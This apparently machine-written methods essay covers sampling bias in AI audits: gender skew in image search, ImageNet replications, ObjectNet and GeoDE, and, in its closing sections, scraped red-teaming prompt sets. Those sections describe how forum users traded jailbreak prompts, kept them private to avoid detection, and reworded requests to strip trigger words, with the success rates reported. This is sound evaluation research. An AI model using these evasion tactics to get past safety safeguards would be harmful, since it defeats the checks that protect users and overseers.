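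Results for some queries depend on location. Perreault, Dau and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing the Aftermath of the Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization Decision*, ran searches about abortion from 65 places in 13 US states. A search for a clinic "near me" from Temple, Texas, returned local advertisements, map listings and web results. Results also vary between countries. *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms* (2022) searched for the word "person" in the main language of each of 37 countries and found that men made up a larger share of the first 100 images in countries with greater gender inequality.

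Personalization, the adjustment of results to an individual user, seems to have a smaller effect than many people expect. *Scaling up Search Engine Audits* (Ulloa, Makhortykh and Urman, 2021) reviews experiments with simulated users. In one, only browsing history and location significantly changed Google's results, while age and gender did not. In another, only 2.5 percent of 1,200 Google News results were exclusive to any of four invented personas. More recently, Grossman and colleagues compared results from a signed-in browser and an automated service and found an overlap of 0.79, versus 0.81 between two runs of the service. Auditors can easily remove most of this effect by starting each search from a browser with no history, as Ulloa and colleagues do. The results then show what an anonymous user would see, which differs slightly from what any actual user sees.

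Unlike ranking, safe-search filters remove results altogether. In 2003 Ben Edelman, then at Harvard's Berkman Center, reported that Google's SafeSearch was blocking at least tens of thousands of pages with no sexually explicit content, including pages from schools, news organizations and governments. That figure is too old to apply to today's filter, but the risk to an audit remains. If an audit tests whether a model recognizes explicit pictures, a filter can remove most of the target population. If it tests recognition of medical pictures, the filter may remove some of those by mistake. Auditors should record the filter setting, since a default they never checked can determine what their sample contains.

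### Who appears in pictures of jobs

Gender in pictures of occupations is the most thoroughly studied case of ranking bias, largely because the census provides a target population to compare the pictures with.

Kay and colleagues began with 96 occupations and had three online workers say whether each picture showed women, men or both. They dropped the occupations that a search engine handles badly. "Dishwasher" returned machines, "baker" returned people named Baker, and pictures of hairdressers usually included a customer. They compared the remaining 45 occupations with US labor statistics. They estimated that in an occupation with equal numbers of women and men, women would make up about 45 percent of the pictures (95 percent interval: 38.9 to 48.2). The results also showed signs of exaggerating stereotypes, with male-dominated jobs looking even more male, but the statistical support for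 this was weaker (p = 0.06).

In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) repeated the exercise on a far larger scale. They took 3,495 social categories, from "physicist" to "neighbour", downloaded the top 100 Google pictures for each in August 2020, and hired 6,392 people to classify the faces. Across the 685 occupations with matching labor statistics, women averaged 46 percent of workers and 42.5 percent of the faces (0.08 and 0.15 on a scale from −1, all women, to 1, all men). The results held when the researchers ran the searches from Amsterdam, Bangalore, Frankfurt, Singapore and Toronto.

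An average bias of this size would be harmless in many audits. But the bias can be much larger for a single query, as with the 16-point gap for "CEO", and an audit often depends on a handful of queries.

Some of the skew probably comes from the web itself rather than from Google's ranking. Guilbeault and colleagues found similar patterns in pictures from Wikipedia and the film database IMDb, which they did not collect through a ranked search. Ranking may add to the skew. When Kay and colleagues showed people sets of eight pictures, participants preferred ones that matched the usual gender for the job, and they rated results for male-dominated jobs higher when more of the pictures showed men. A search engine that learns from users' clicks would tend to rank such pictures higher.

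The bias doesn't always run against women. In *Demographic Disparities in AI-Generated Versus Search-Engine-Sourced Images of Ophthalmologists* (2026), men made up 64 percent of the eye doctors in search results, but 73 percent of eye doctors in the United States and 71 percent in Canada. The paper suggests that institutions may be choosing pictures to promote diversity. Because the bias can run either way, an auditor has to measure the gender skew for each query rather than apply a standard correction. Search results may also be skewed by skin tone and age, but there is less data to compare them against. Gleason and colleagues (2024) found that results for general searches about people clustered around light skin and younger ages, according to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026).

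Measuring bias on one query may not be enough. After the early studies drew attention to "CEO", Google's results for it improved. In *Has CEO Gender Bias Really Been Fixed?*, Feng and Shah (2022) tested whether the improvement held when the query changed slightly. The University of Washington reported that a search for an occupation such as "CEO" now returned women and men in proportions that matched current statistics, but that adding "United States" lowered the share of women again. The researchers could trigger high levels of gender bias this way on Google, Baidu, Naver and Yandex.

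The added words should have made almost no difference, since most of the pictures an American would see for "CEO" are presumably of American executives anyway. A likely explanation is that someone had adjusted the results for the well-known query and left the general ranking alone, although outsiders can't confirm this. An auditor therefore needs to check the exact queries used to build the test set, because a reassuring result for the famous query is poor evidence about similar ones. Feng and Shah also propose three algorithms that reorder the results to balance them, but reordering can only use pictures the engine has already returned.

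### Questions that a search engine picked

Auditors often take their queries from the search engine as well. This makes the selection harder to see than when auditors write the queries by hand, although it looks more objective.

Perreault and colleagues started with four terms, including "abortion law" and "roe v. wade", and expanded them to 1,004 queries using Google Trends and Google's autocomplete suggestions. They read through the list and found that it lacked queries reflecting an anti-abortion viewpoint. They then added phrases from the websites of campaign groups on both sides until the list had 98 queries worded from that viewpoint and 86 from the opposing one. Without this check, the study would have accurately recorded the search results for an unbalanced set of queries.

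Medical researchers testing chatbots have relied on a similar source, the "People also ask" box in Google's search results. In a 2023 study of joint replacement, Jeremy Dubin and colleagues searched for "total knee replacement" and "total hip replacement" and took the first ten questions for each. They also asked ChatGPT to list the most frequently asked questions for the same terms. Only 5 of the 20 questions were similar. This shows that the list of "most common questions" depends on the source, but not that Google's list was wrong, since ChatGPT's list isn't a record of what patients ask.

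The questions in such a test are usually meant to represent those that patients bring to a chatbot. Google's questions are short and general, and each comes with an answer that Google has found on a web page. A patient might instead write three paragraphs about a swollen knee, a heart condition and four medications. A question like that will not appear in the box, and it is harder to answer and more dangerous to get wrong. A chatbot's score on Google's questions therefore probably overstates how well it would do with real patients. Records of real conversations, shared with patients' consent, would be a better source but are harder to get.

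Selecting test items through a search engine can also be sensible. In *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (March 2025), Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested eight AI search tools. They took ten articles from each of 20 publishers and asked each tool to identify each article from an excerpt. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results. The tools answered more than 60 percent of the 1,600 queries incorrectly.

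Every article was easy to find, so the excerpts are suitable for testing whether these tools failed at a task that ordinary search could do. They are too easy for estimating how often AI search misidentifies news articles in general, and the true error rate at the time was probably higher. The selection could also favor tools that search through Google's index, where every article was guaranteed to appear and rank well. Tools that use Bing had no such guarantee, and the two engines' results overlap very little.

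### What the skew does to a score

Suppose a company wants to know how often a classifier makes mistakes on pictures of people in some profession. Women are 30 percent of that profession but only 11 percent of the top search results. The classifier is wrong on 20 percent of the women and 5 percent of the men. Its true error rate is

$$0.30\times0.20+0.70\times0.05=0.095,$$

or 9.5 percent. On the retrieved pictures, the auditor will on average measure

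$$0.11\times0.20+0.89\times0.05=0.0665,$$

or about 6.7 percent. The audit misses almost a third of the errors even though every label is correct. With two groups, the size of the mistake is the difference in shares times the difference in error rates, here $(0.11-0.30)\times(0.20-0.05)=-0.0285$.

The auditor can correct this by weighting each picture by its group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Each picture of a woman then counts as $0.30/0.11\approx2.73$ pictures, and each picture of a man as $0.70/0.89\approx0.79$. In a set of 100 pictures with 11 women and 89 men, the expected number of errors is 2.2 among the women and 4.45 among the men. After weighting, these become 6.0 and 3.5, for a total of 9.5 out of 100, which matches the error rate in the population.

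The correction makes the estimate less precise, because almost two-thirds of the errors now come from 11 pictures. By the usual approximation, the 95 percent interval widens from about 5 points on either side to about 8. Retrieving more pictures of women would narrow it. One way is to add the gender to the query, as Guilbeault and colleagues did to collect another 491,169 pictures, but someone still has to check the results. Before the Swiss elections of 2023, image searches for the names of women candidates returned as many men as women, according to *Campaigning through the lens of Google* (2025).

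Reweighting also assumes that the women who were easy to find resemble the women who were not, which can easily be false. Kay and colleagues found many sexualized pictures of women who almost certainly did not do the job in question, which they call the "sexy construction worker problem". More generally, people rated pictures as less professional when the person's gender was unusual for the job. For a different profession, the error could go the other way. If the retrieved pictures of women in the example are mostly polished studio portraits, the classifier might be wrong on 12 percent of them instead of 20, and the reweighted error rate would be 7.1 percent, still well below 9.5. The proportions of women and men would be correct, so checking them would not reveal the remaining error.

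Weighting can't account for a group that never appears, but the auditor can still work out how far off the score might be. For example, 5 percent of the profession might work in places where hardly anyone posts good photographs, so that no pictures of them reach the top 100. If the classifier's error rate on everyone else is 9.5 percent, its overall error rate could range from 9.0 percent, if it makes no mistakes on the missing group, to 14.0 percent, if it is always wrong about them. More searching with the same query and cutoff won't narrow that range. The auditor can report the range, limit the claim to the groups that were tested, or find pictures of the missing group some other way.

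An auditor also has to know that the group exists. Gender is an obvious thing to check, and labor statistics on it are publicly available, but nobody publishes the share of a profession that works in poor light.

### Drawing pages at random from the index

Another approach is to avoid the ranking. In *Random Sampling from a Search Engine's Index*, first published in 2006, Ziv Bar-Yossef and Maxim Gurevich showed how to do this using only the public search box.

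The auditor prepares a large pool of phrases and picks one at random. If it matches more than $k$ pages, where $k$ is the most the engine will show, the auditor discards it, because the ranking would decide which matches were visible. Otherwise, the auditor keeps it with probability $n_q/k$, where $n_q$ is the number of matching pages, and then picks one of those pages at random. The ranking therefore doesn't affect which page is picked.

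Pages that contain many phrases from the pool would still turn up too often. So the auditor downloads the page, counts the usable pool phrases in it, $m(d)$, and keeps the page with probability $1/m(d)$. With $|P|$ phrases in the pool, the chance that a single attempt ends with page $d$ is

$$\sum_{q\text{ in }d}\frac{1}{|P|}\cdot\frac{n_q}{k}\cdot\frac{1}{n_q}\cdot\frac{1}{m(d)}=\frac{1}{|P|\,k},$$

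which is the same for every page that contains at least one usable phrase. A page with ten such phrases comes up ten times as often as a page with one, and the auditor throws it away nine times out of ten. The count $m(d)$ is in effect the page's retrievability when all queries have equal weight, so the method works by dividing retrievability out.

The method can never draw a page that has no pool phrases or only very common ones. The count is an estimate in practice, because finding out which phrases are usable takes more searches, and the page the auditor downloads may differ from the copy in the index. The method also wastes most of its queries, and search engines restrict automated use. Ulloa and colleagues found that Yandex allowed so few requests from one address that they collected only its first page of text and news results. Perreault and colleagues, who paused between searches to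 stay within Google's limits, needed one and a half to three hours to run their list once for a single location.

A random page is also unlikely to be useful for a particular test. If one indexed page in 10,000 has a picture of a chief executive, collecting 1,000 such pictures would take about 10 million random pages. Restricting the pool to phrases that contain "chief executive" would greatly reduce that number but miss pages that use other words. The resulting sample could give a rough estimate of $w$, the share of women among CEO pictures on the web, and so of how much of the 16-point gap came from the ordering. Correcting for the difference between the web and the workforce would still require labor statistics.

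## Test images found online compared with images collected on purpose

Auditors can avoid search results by paying people to take photographs. This costs far more than scraping, so auditors need to know how much the collection method alone changes a model's score. Researchers have studied this mostly for object recognition, where a model names the object in a picture.

### Repeating a web collection

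ImageNet is the best-known test of object recognition. Its creators searched for objects by name on image search engines and had online workers pick out the pictures that matched. The usual version has 1,000 kinds of object, and its 50,000 test pictures come almost entirely from the photo-sharing site Flickr.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated ImageNet's collection process with Flickr photographs from the period just after ImageNet. They sorted the results by upload date because Flickr's "relevance" ranking might rely on models trained on ImageNet and so favor pictures those models already recognize. At least ten workers judged each of the 208,145 candidates, along with some original ImageNet pictures. The share of workers who accept a picture is its *selection frequency*. For each kind of object, the researchers drew ten new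 pictures whose selection frequencies matched the spread in ImageNet, then reviewed every picture by hand. The resulting 10,000 pictures make up ImageNetV2.

Models scored about 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new pictures. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9 percent to 72.2 percent. But the models' ranking hardly changed, so an auditor comparing two models would usually have picked the same one as better with either set.

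The researchers also built two easier sets from the same candidates. The average score was only 3.2 points below ImageNet's on pictures that at least 70 percent of workers had accepted, and 2.1 points above it on the ten pictures of each object that workers accepted most often. Changing only the filtering rule could therefore move the average by 14 points, even though the researchers had checked the labels in all three sets.

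### Where most of the drop came from

Recht and colleagues suspected their pictures were slightly harder than ImageNet's, although they had matched the selection frequencies to prevent this. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in the matching.

Ten workers give only a rough estimate of what share of people would accept a picture. The errors in these estimates average out over all pictures, but not over pictures chosen for their scores. Engstrom and colleagues compare the problem to matching two piles of coins, one rigged to land heads every time and the other fair. If someone flips every coin ten times and keeps only the fair coins that landed heads each time, their records will be identical to those of the rigged coins, but they will land heads only half the time in later flips.

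An invented example shows how this works with pictures. Suppose 90 percent of people accept a clear picture and 50 percent accept a murky one. In ImageNet, which has already been through a filter, 80 percent of pictures are clear. Among the new candidates from Flickr, only 20 percent are. A clear picture gets exactly eight votes out of ten 19.4 percent of the time, and a murky one 4.4 percent of the time. The chance that a picture with eight votes is clear is therefore

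$$\frac{0.8\times0.194}{0.8\times0.194+0.2\times0.044}\approx0.95$$

if it comes from ImageNet, and

$$\frac{0.2\times0.194}{0.2\times0.194+0.8\times0.044}\approx0.52$$

if it comes from the new candidates. Matching eight votes with eight votes replaces pictures that are nearly all clear with pictures that are murky about half the time.

More votes reduce the problem but don't remove it. In the paper's simplified model, the true selection frequencies follow a $\text{Beta}(\alpha,\beta)$ distribution in the Flickr pool and $\text{Beta}(\alpha+1,\beta)$ in ImageNet. Matching on the votes of $n$ workers then produces the mixture

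$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{ImageNet}}+\frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{Flickr}}.$$

With $\alpha=\beta=2$, the unfiltered pool makes up 29 percent of this mixture for ten workers and 9 percent for 40.

Engstrom and colleagues tested the explanation by showing each picture in both sets to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2 percent for ImageNet and 80.7 percent for ImageNetV2, whereas Recht and colleagues had measured 71 and 73. Better pay and screening of workers may explain why both figures rose, but the workers did not know which set a picture came from. The original votes also support the explanation, because the gap in model accuracy grew from 12 points to 14 when Engstrom and colleagues redid the matching with five votes per picture instead of ten.

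They then reweighted ImageNetV2 to match ImageNet on the new selection frequencies, which cut the average gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. Since 40 votes are also a noisy measure, they corrected for the remaining noise in two ways. The jackknife, which estimates bias by leaving out one worker at a time, reduced the gap to 4.6 points, and a statistical model of the true frequencies reduced it to 3.6, give or take 1.5. So the flawed matching probably accounts for about 8 of the 11.7 points.

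Some of the rest may come from differences in how strict individual workers are. Two groups of workers, years apart, also approved ImageNet's pictures, while only one group approved the new ones. Researchers may also have tuned their models to ImageNet's test pictures. Recht and colleagues had argued against this because each point gained on ImageNet came with 1.1 points on the new set, the opposite of what they would expect from tuning. After the correction, the figure is 1.01 ± 0.09, which weakens that argument.

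### Photographs taken for the test

Both of those sets came from Flickr. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) instead paid online workers to photograph objects in their own homes. Each worker picked an object from a short list, and a phone app randomly assigned one of four rooms, one of 50 rotations and one of three camera angles. The researchers kept 50,000 photographs of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also in ImageNet.

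Models trained on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on the purpose-collected pictures of those 113 object types than on ImageNet's own. The randomly chosen rotations, rooms and camera angles explain much of the drop. ResNet-152's accuracy differed by about 20 points between the best and worst rotations, about 15 between the best and worst rooms, and about 15 between the best and worst camera angles. When the researchers counted only pictures with favorable settings, most of the lost accuracy came back.

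Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, attributed part of the drop to the many photographs that show several objects, since ImageNet models are trained to label one. Cropping each photograph to the labeled object recovered 10 to 15 points of the reported drop. Borji also found some wrong labels and some objects that people could barely recognize. Even on generous assumptions, a gap of at least 15 points remained.

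In *GeoDE*, Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) varied where the objects came from. Through the data company Appen, they paid more than 4,500 people for 61,940 photographs of 40 kinds of object, spread about evenly over six world regions. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on captioned pictures from the web, recognized 85.8 percent of the objects from Europe and 78.7 percent of those from Africa. A model trained on ImageNet had a similar gap, recognizing 69.9 percent of the objects from Europe and 62.7 percent of those from Africa. The gap between regions could be much larger for individual kinds of object. CLIP recognized 95 percent of stoves from the Americas and 67 percent of those from East Asia.

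CLIP averages 82.5 percent over the six regions, so an audit that used only the European photographs would have overstated its average by about 3 points, a modest error. Scraped sets tend to have hardly any African pictures, and a set like that can't reveal the 7-point gap, which is a more serious problem.

Dollar Street is a collection of photographs of household objects that records each household's income. According to *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025), it has 38,479 pictures from 63 countries, with monthly incomes from about $27 to $19,671 after adjustment for local prices. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019) tested six recognition systems on Dollar Street pictures and found that accuracy rose with income. This held for the 2,221 pictures from India alone, so differences between countries can't fully explain the pattern.

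Comparisons between regions in Dollar Street are harder to interpret. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) counts 2,141 low-income and 280 high-income pictures from Africa, but no low-income pictures from Europe. Any comparison of the two continents is therefore partly a comparison of incomes.

### Current models

The strongest models no longer show the large drop on ObjectNet. In 2019, ResNet-152 correctly named 29 percent of the objects in the 113 shared kinds. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports these scores, in percent, for its own models and for Google's SigLIP 2. Both families learned from billions of captioned web pictures.

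| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet, shared kinds | ObjectNet, all kinds | Dollar Street |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2, small | 78.2 | 71.4 | 73.6 | 59.1 | 55.9 |
| Perception Encoder, small | 78.4 | 71.7 | 71.9 | 58.3 | 52.1 |
| SigLIP 2, largest | 85.0 | 79.8 | 88.0 | 78.1 | 59.3 |
| Perception Encoder, largest | 85.4 | 80.2 | 88.2 | 79.0 | 62.3 |

Most of the columns use different lists of objects, so a score of 88.2 on ObjectNet doesn't mean that its photographs are now easier for models than ImageNet's. ImageNet and ImageNetV2 share a list, and the gap between them is 5.2 points for the best model here, about half the gap for the best model in 2019. Some of the gain on ObjectNet could come from training on its pictures, which have been online for years.

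The choice of test set matters most when models are close. The two small models are nearly tied on ImageNet, but SigLIP 2 leads by almost 4 points on Dollar Street. The income gap has also persisted. *SigLIP 2* (2025) reports a gap of up to 28.1 points between income groups for the largest model. For one mid-sized model that exists in both generations, the gap shrank only from 29.2 points to 28.1.

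### What commissioned photographs leave out

When people are paid to take photographs for a dataset, their instructions shape what it contains. GeoDE's contributors had to photograph a single object in good light, with nothing in front of it, filling at least a quarter of the frame. A model used in a dim, crowded kitchen will be given pictures that GeoDE's checkers would have rejected. The wording of the instructions also mattered, as stoves were scarce until the researchers defined a stove as any electric, gas or induction cooking surface.

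ObjectNet contains only indoor objects that people can safely move, so it has no beds or fire alarms. About 48 percent of the photographs submitted for it were thrown out, many because workers who didn't have the object had photographed a screen instead.

Ramaswamy and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell which image set a picture came from. It was right 96.3 percent of the time when distinguishing GeoDE from a set scraped from Flickr, and 96.1 percent when distinguishing GeoDE from Dollar Street. Differences in regions and objects explain part of this. Still, two deliberately collected sets were about as easy to tell apart as a commissioned set and a scraped one. This fits the earlier finding that two hand-annotated probe sets can lead to different names for the same neuron.

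A dataset balanced by region can still be unbalanced by country. For ten of GeoDE's objects, *GeoDiv* (2026) counts 1,661 pictures from Japan, 476 from South Korea and 432 from China, so most of the East Asian pictures come from Japan. It counts none from India or the United States.

Such gaps are expensive to fill. GeoDE cost about $67,000, or $1.08 per picture, not including the researchers' time, and it has only about 258 pictures of each object from each region. That is enough to establish the difference in stoves between the Americas and East Asia. But only 15 of the stove pictures come from China, and an accuracy of 67 percent on 15 pictures has a margin of error of about plus or minus 24 points.

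A harder test set isn't necessarily more representative. Suppose a model recognizes 90 percent of upright chairs and 50 percent of chairs in other positions. In homes where 95 percent of chairs are upright, its accuracy is 88 percent. In a set where random rotation leaves only 10 percent of them upright, its accuracy is 54 percent. The lower figure is useful to someone building a robot that will often encounter chairs that aren't upright, but it is a poor estimate for ordinary rooms. Because ObjectNet records the settings for each photograph, an auditor who knew how chairs are usually positioned could reweight the results.

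### Generated pictures

Image generators and 3D software are a third source of test pictures. They can produce rare scenes cheaply, and the auditor decides what each picture should show. It is still unclear whether models that do well on these pictures also do well on photographs.

*Do Vision-Language Models See Urban Scenes as People Do?* (2025) compared how models and people describe 50 realistic synthetic street scenes and 50 photographs. Models agreed with people somewhat less on the synthetic scenes, but the ranking of the models stayed the same. The two sets show different streets, so some of the difference in agreement may come from what is in the pictures rather than from whether they are synthetic.

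*What's in Common?* (2025) asked models which objects several scenes share. Synthetic scenes were again generally harder than photographs, but the difference was smaller for weaker models. If strong models' scores drop more than weak models' scores on synthetic scenes, testing on those scenes understates the differences between models, and two models with similar scores could swap ranks. The synthetic scenes were also odder than the photographs, with objects such as a rubber duck the size of a remote control.

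The clearest failure is in *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026), which trained a standard classifier on pictures from one generator at a time, then tested each version on real photographs and on new pictures from the same generator. The version trained on pictures from the generator Qwen scored 97.9 percent on generated pictures and 9.9 percent on photographs. The version trained on pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older generator, scored highest on photographs, at 45.5 percent, but its score on generated pictures, 79.6 percent, was among the lowest.

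Each classifier had its own generated test set, so the results aren't directly comparable. They do show what can happen when a model has trained on pictures from the same generator that made its test. An auditor who doesn't know what a model trained on can't rule this out, and should at least compare its results on pictures from several generators with its results on some photographs.

### Claims each kind of set can support

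Unless two models are nearly tied, their accuracy on a web collection like ImageNetV2 is good evidence of which one better recognizes the kind of pictures people post online. An accuracy figure from such a set means little unless you know how the images were filtered.

ObjectNet supports causal claims about rotation because its app assigned rotations at random. A large difference in accuracy between rotations is good evidence that rotation affects the model, although some objects were easier to turn than others. GeoDE supports comparisons between regions for its 40 kinds of object in clear photographs, but not a claim about India. An auditor using Dollar Street can say that accuracy falls as household income falls, and can check this within a single country that has enough pictures.

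Generated pictures are good for finding failures and for changing one detail of a scene while keeping the rest fixed, but not for estimating how often a model fails on photographs.

The best test of a claim about a model's accuracy in a particular product is a random sample of the pictures its users submit, labeled by people. Four hundred pictures would be enough to estimate accuracy to within about 5 percentage points. Outside auditors seldom have access to such pictures.

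## Prompts scraped from the web for red-teaming

Outside auditors rarely have a random sample of the harmful requests that people send to AI models. Many have instead collected prompts from the public web and measured how often a model responds harmfully. This gives the model's failure rate on those prompts, but people often read it as the failure rate in ordinary use, or as a measure of how badly the model can fail when someone is determined to make it.

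A model's failure rate in ordinary use can be very different from an attacker's chance of success. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 2 percent of harmful prompts. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the model fails on 0.002 percent of ordinary requests, but someone who makes 50 independent attempts has a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of safety testing, warns that a low failure rate on one prompt set doesn't show that a model is robust, and that a high rate against attackers who adapt to the model doesn't describe the risk from ordinary users. Most safety benchmarks also run each prompt only once, according to *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), so a model that fails occasionally can look the same as one that never fails.

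### Sentence openings and image prompts

The sentences in RealToxicityPrompts came from OpenWebText, a collection of about 8 million English documents. The collection includes only pages linked from Reddit posts with a popularity score of at least 3. Gehman and colleagues point out that Reddit's users skew male. They also traced at least 3 percent of the documents to links shared in communities that Reddit had banned or restricted.

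RealToxicityPrompts scored sentences with the Perspective API, which automatically estimates how likely a text is to be toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. It took equal numbers of sentences from four toxicity bands, so a quarter of them scored at least 0.75, whereas only 2.1 percent of documents in the web collection they came from scored at least 0.5.

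The best-known result concerns openings that were not toxic themselves. GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model in 2020, continued 50 percent of them with toxic text at least once in 25 tries. For toxic openings the figure was 87 percent. The 50 percent is easy to misread as a rate per continuation. If every opening had the same chance $p$ of a toxic continuation, then

$$1-(1-p)^{25}=0.5,\qquad p\approx0.027,$$

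or about one continuation in 37. Openings differ in practice, so the true average is higher than that, but the published figure alone doesn't show by how much.

Splitting the sentences in half also distorts comparisons with human writing. If a sentence scored high for toxicity as a whole but has a harmless opening, its second half is probably toxic. *GLaM* (2021), which describes a Google language model, gives this way of selecting sentences as the reason human continuations of harmless openings are relatively toxic. A model's writing can therefore seem less toxic than people's writing on the web because the researchers picked so many sentences with toxic endings.

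The corresponding set for image generators is I2P, short for "inappropriate image prompts". In *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022), Schramowski, Brack and colleagues took the prompts from Lexica, a search site for pictures made with Stable Diffusion. They searched for 26 keywords covering seven kinds of content, such as violence and hate, and kept the prompts behind the top 250 pictures for each keyword. Removing duplicates left 4,703 prompts. They then generated ten pictures from each prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4, and two image classifiers flagged 39 percent of the pictures as inappropriate.

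Lexica ranks pictures by how well they match the search term, so the researchers were in effect choosing prompts that had already led Stable Diffusion to produce something like that term, and then testing Stable Diffusion on them. Part of the 39 percent reflects that choice. I2P comparisons with other image generators are unfair to Stable Diffusion, because nobody picked the prompts for the other generators' failures.

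It is also unclear how explicit the prompts are. The Perspective API rated only 1.5 percent of them as toxic. But the filter on Midjourney, a commercial image generator, would have blocked 34 percent, according to *Distilling Adversarial Prompts from Safety Benchmarks* (2023). Stable Diffusion's original hosting had no such filter, so users could ask openly for what they wanted. An audit of a filtered service would need to exclude blocked prompts or count them separately, because they never reach the model.

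Researchers still use these prompts. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) tests image models with 220 prompts from I2P, 404 others from Lexica and 500 from the message board 4chan. The I2P prompts came from an earlier study that sampled only prompts whose images already carried an "unsafe" flag, so they are even more heavily selected for failure than I2P as a whole.

### Attack prompts from forums

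After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, its users began trading *jailbreak prompts*, texts meant to get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 15,140 prompts dating from December 2022 to December 2023, from 14 sources across Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets. They classed 1,405 of these as jailbreak prompts, mostly because the people who posted them had tagged them that way.

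Four of the 14 sources supplied 1,020 of the 1,405 jailbreak prompts. On the largest source, a website called FlowGPT, 90 percent of the jailbreak prompts were for GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. For Discord, the researchers searched a directory for servers about ChatGPT and kept six of the 20 with the most members, so smaller or more secretive groups had little chance of inclusion.

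Some users also kept their prompts out of public view on purpose. Shen and colleagues found people on Discord asking others not to repost prompts, to avoid detection. One family of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. A prompt that never leaves a private channel is missing from every scraped set, and probably from the developer's records too.

The prompts that did spread were often copies of one another. The researchers compared the texts and found 131 families of similar prompts, the 11 largest of which had at least nine members each. Websites encouraged the copying. JailbreakChat, one of the 14 sources, ranked prompts by users' votes (*JailbreaksOverTime*, 2025). As with a search engine's cutoff, people who read only the top of such a list all see the same prompts.

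Shen and colleagues tested five prompts from each of the 11 large families on questions that GPT-4 had written about 13 topics in OpenAI's usage policy. GPT-3.5 answered 68.5 percent of the questions with a jailbreak prompt and 41.0 percent without one. The topics included political campaigning and legal opinions, where the model usually answered even without a jailbreak prompt. The prompts made far more difference for illegal activity, raising the rate from 5.3 to 51.7 percent.

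After OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 in November 2023, the average success rate of the same jailbreak prompts fell to 10.3 percent. The success rate without a jailbreak prompt was as high as before, at 41.6 percent. When one of the old prompts was attached, the model refused even to add 1 and 1. The researchers suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against such prompts.

The less popular prompts held up better after the update. A sample of 129 from the smaller families had worked 64.4 percent of the time before it, slightly less often than the popular ones, and averaged 16.2 percent afterwards. The best of them still worked 86.7 percent of the time, against 47.7 percent for the best of the popular ones. Reworded versions of the popular prompts averaged between 27 and 39 percent, although the rewording often took the researchers several attempts. An auditor who used only the popular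 prompts, exactly as posted, would have greatly overestimated how much safer the model had become.

### Published prompts and new ones

Developers can read the same forums and papers as auditors and train their models to refuse the prompts they find there. Some collections are meant for both safety training and evaluation, including WildJailbreak, which has 262,000 pairs of prompts and responses generated with tactics from real conversations (*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, 2025). Training on published prompts is a form of training contamination, but it also helps protect against the many attackers who copy them. Auditors still can't assume that the model will refuse new prompts just as reliably.

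Suppose a model fails on 2 percent of published prompts and 30 percent of new ones. If a share $s$ of the test set is published, the expected failure rate is

$$0.02\,s+0.30\,(1-s)=0.30-0.28\,s.$$

For the same model, a set of 90 percent published prompts gives 4.8 percent, while an even mix gives 16 percent. Each figure is accurate for its own mix of prompts.

The mix of published and new prompts can also decide which of two models looks safer. Suppose a second model fails on 6 percent of published prompts and 10 percent of new ones. It scores 6.4 percent on the mostly published set, worse than the first model, but 8 percent on the even mix, half the first model's rate. The ranking flips when the share of published prompts passes 83 percent. An auditor can avoid this by reporting the two rates separately, so that readers can apply whatever mix they expect from real attackers.

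A prompt set's quality has little to do with whether it becomes famous enough for developers to train against. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) examined 31 safety benchmarks and found that adoption correlated with author prominence and with whether the code ran, but not with how well the code met quality standards. Language is also a limit, since OpenWebText kept only English documents. *EvalSafetyGap* points out that whether a safety test is valid can depend on the country as well as the language, so translating English prompts doesn't fully solve the problem.

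### Obvious wording and near-copies

Test sets that researchers write themselves can have similar problems. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) studied three well-known ones, AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. They found that the requests in AdvBench and HarmBench rely heavily on "triggering cues", which are words and phrases with obviously bad connotations, such as "steal" or "without getting caught". They argue that people with bad intentions rarely state them so openly.

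Many of the requests are also near-copies of each other. The researchers measured similarity with a language model that compares the meaning of two sentences. At a similarity threshold of 0.95, more than 45 percent of AdvBench's 520 requests had a near-copy in the set. At 0.85, only about 11 percent were unique, compared with nearly 94 percent of an equally large sample of school math problems. The results depend heavily on the threshold, and there is no standard one. *SafetyFlow* (2025), for example, counts anything above 0.75 as a duplicate.

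Near-copies make a result look more precise than it is. Golchin and Wetter removed them from AdvBench at a similarity threshold of 0.9, which left 207 of its 520 requests. If a model fails on 4 percent of requests, the usual 95 percent confidence interval extends about 1.7 points on either side with 520 independent requests and 2.7 points with 207. Near-copies also give extra weight to the harms that have many of them.

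The researchers then had GPT-5.1 rewrite the requests to remove the cues while keeping the harmful aim. They tested ten models on each set, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4o, all of them older than today's leading models. These were the average failure rates, in percent:

| Test set | Original requests | Rewritten requests |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 3.86 | 87.54 |
| HarmBench | 10.55 | 79.10 |
| StrongREJECT | 3.54 | 88.06 |

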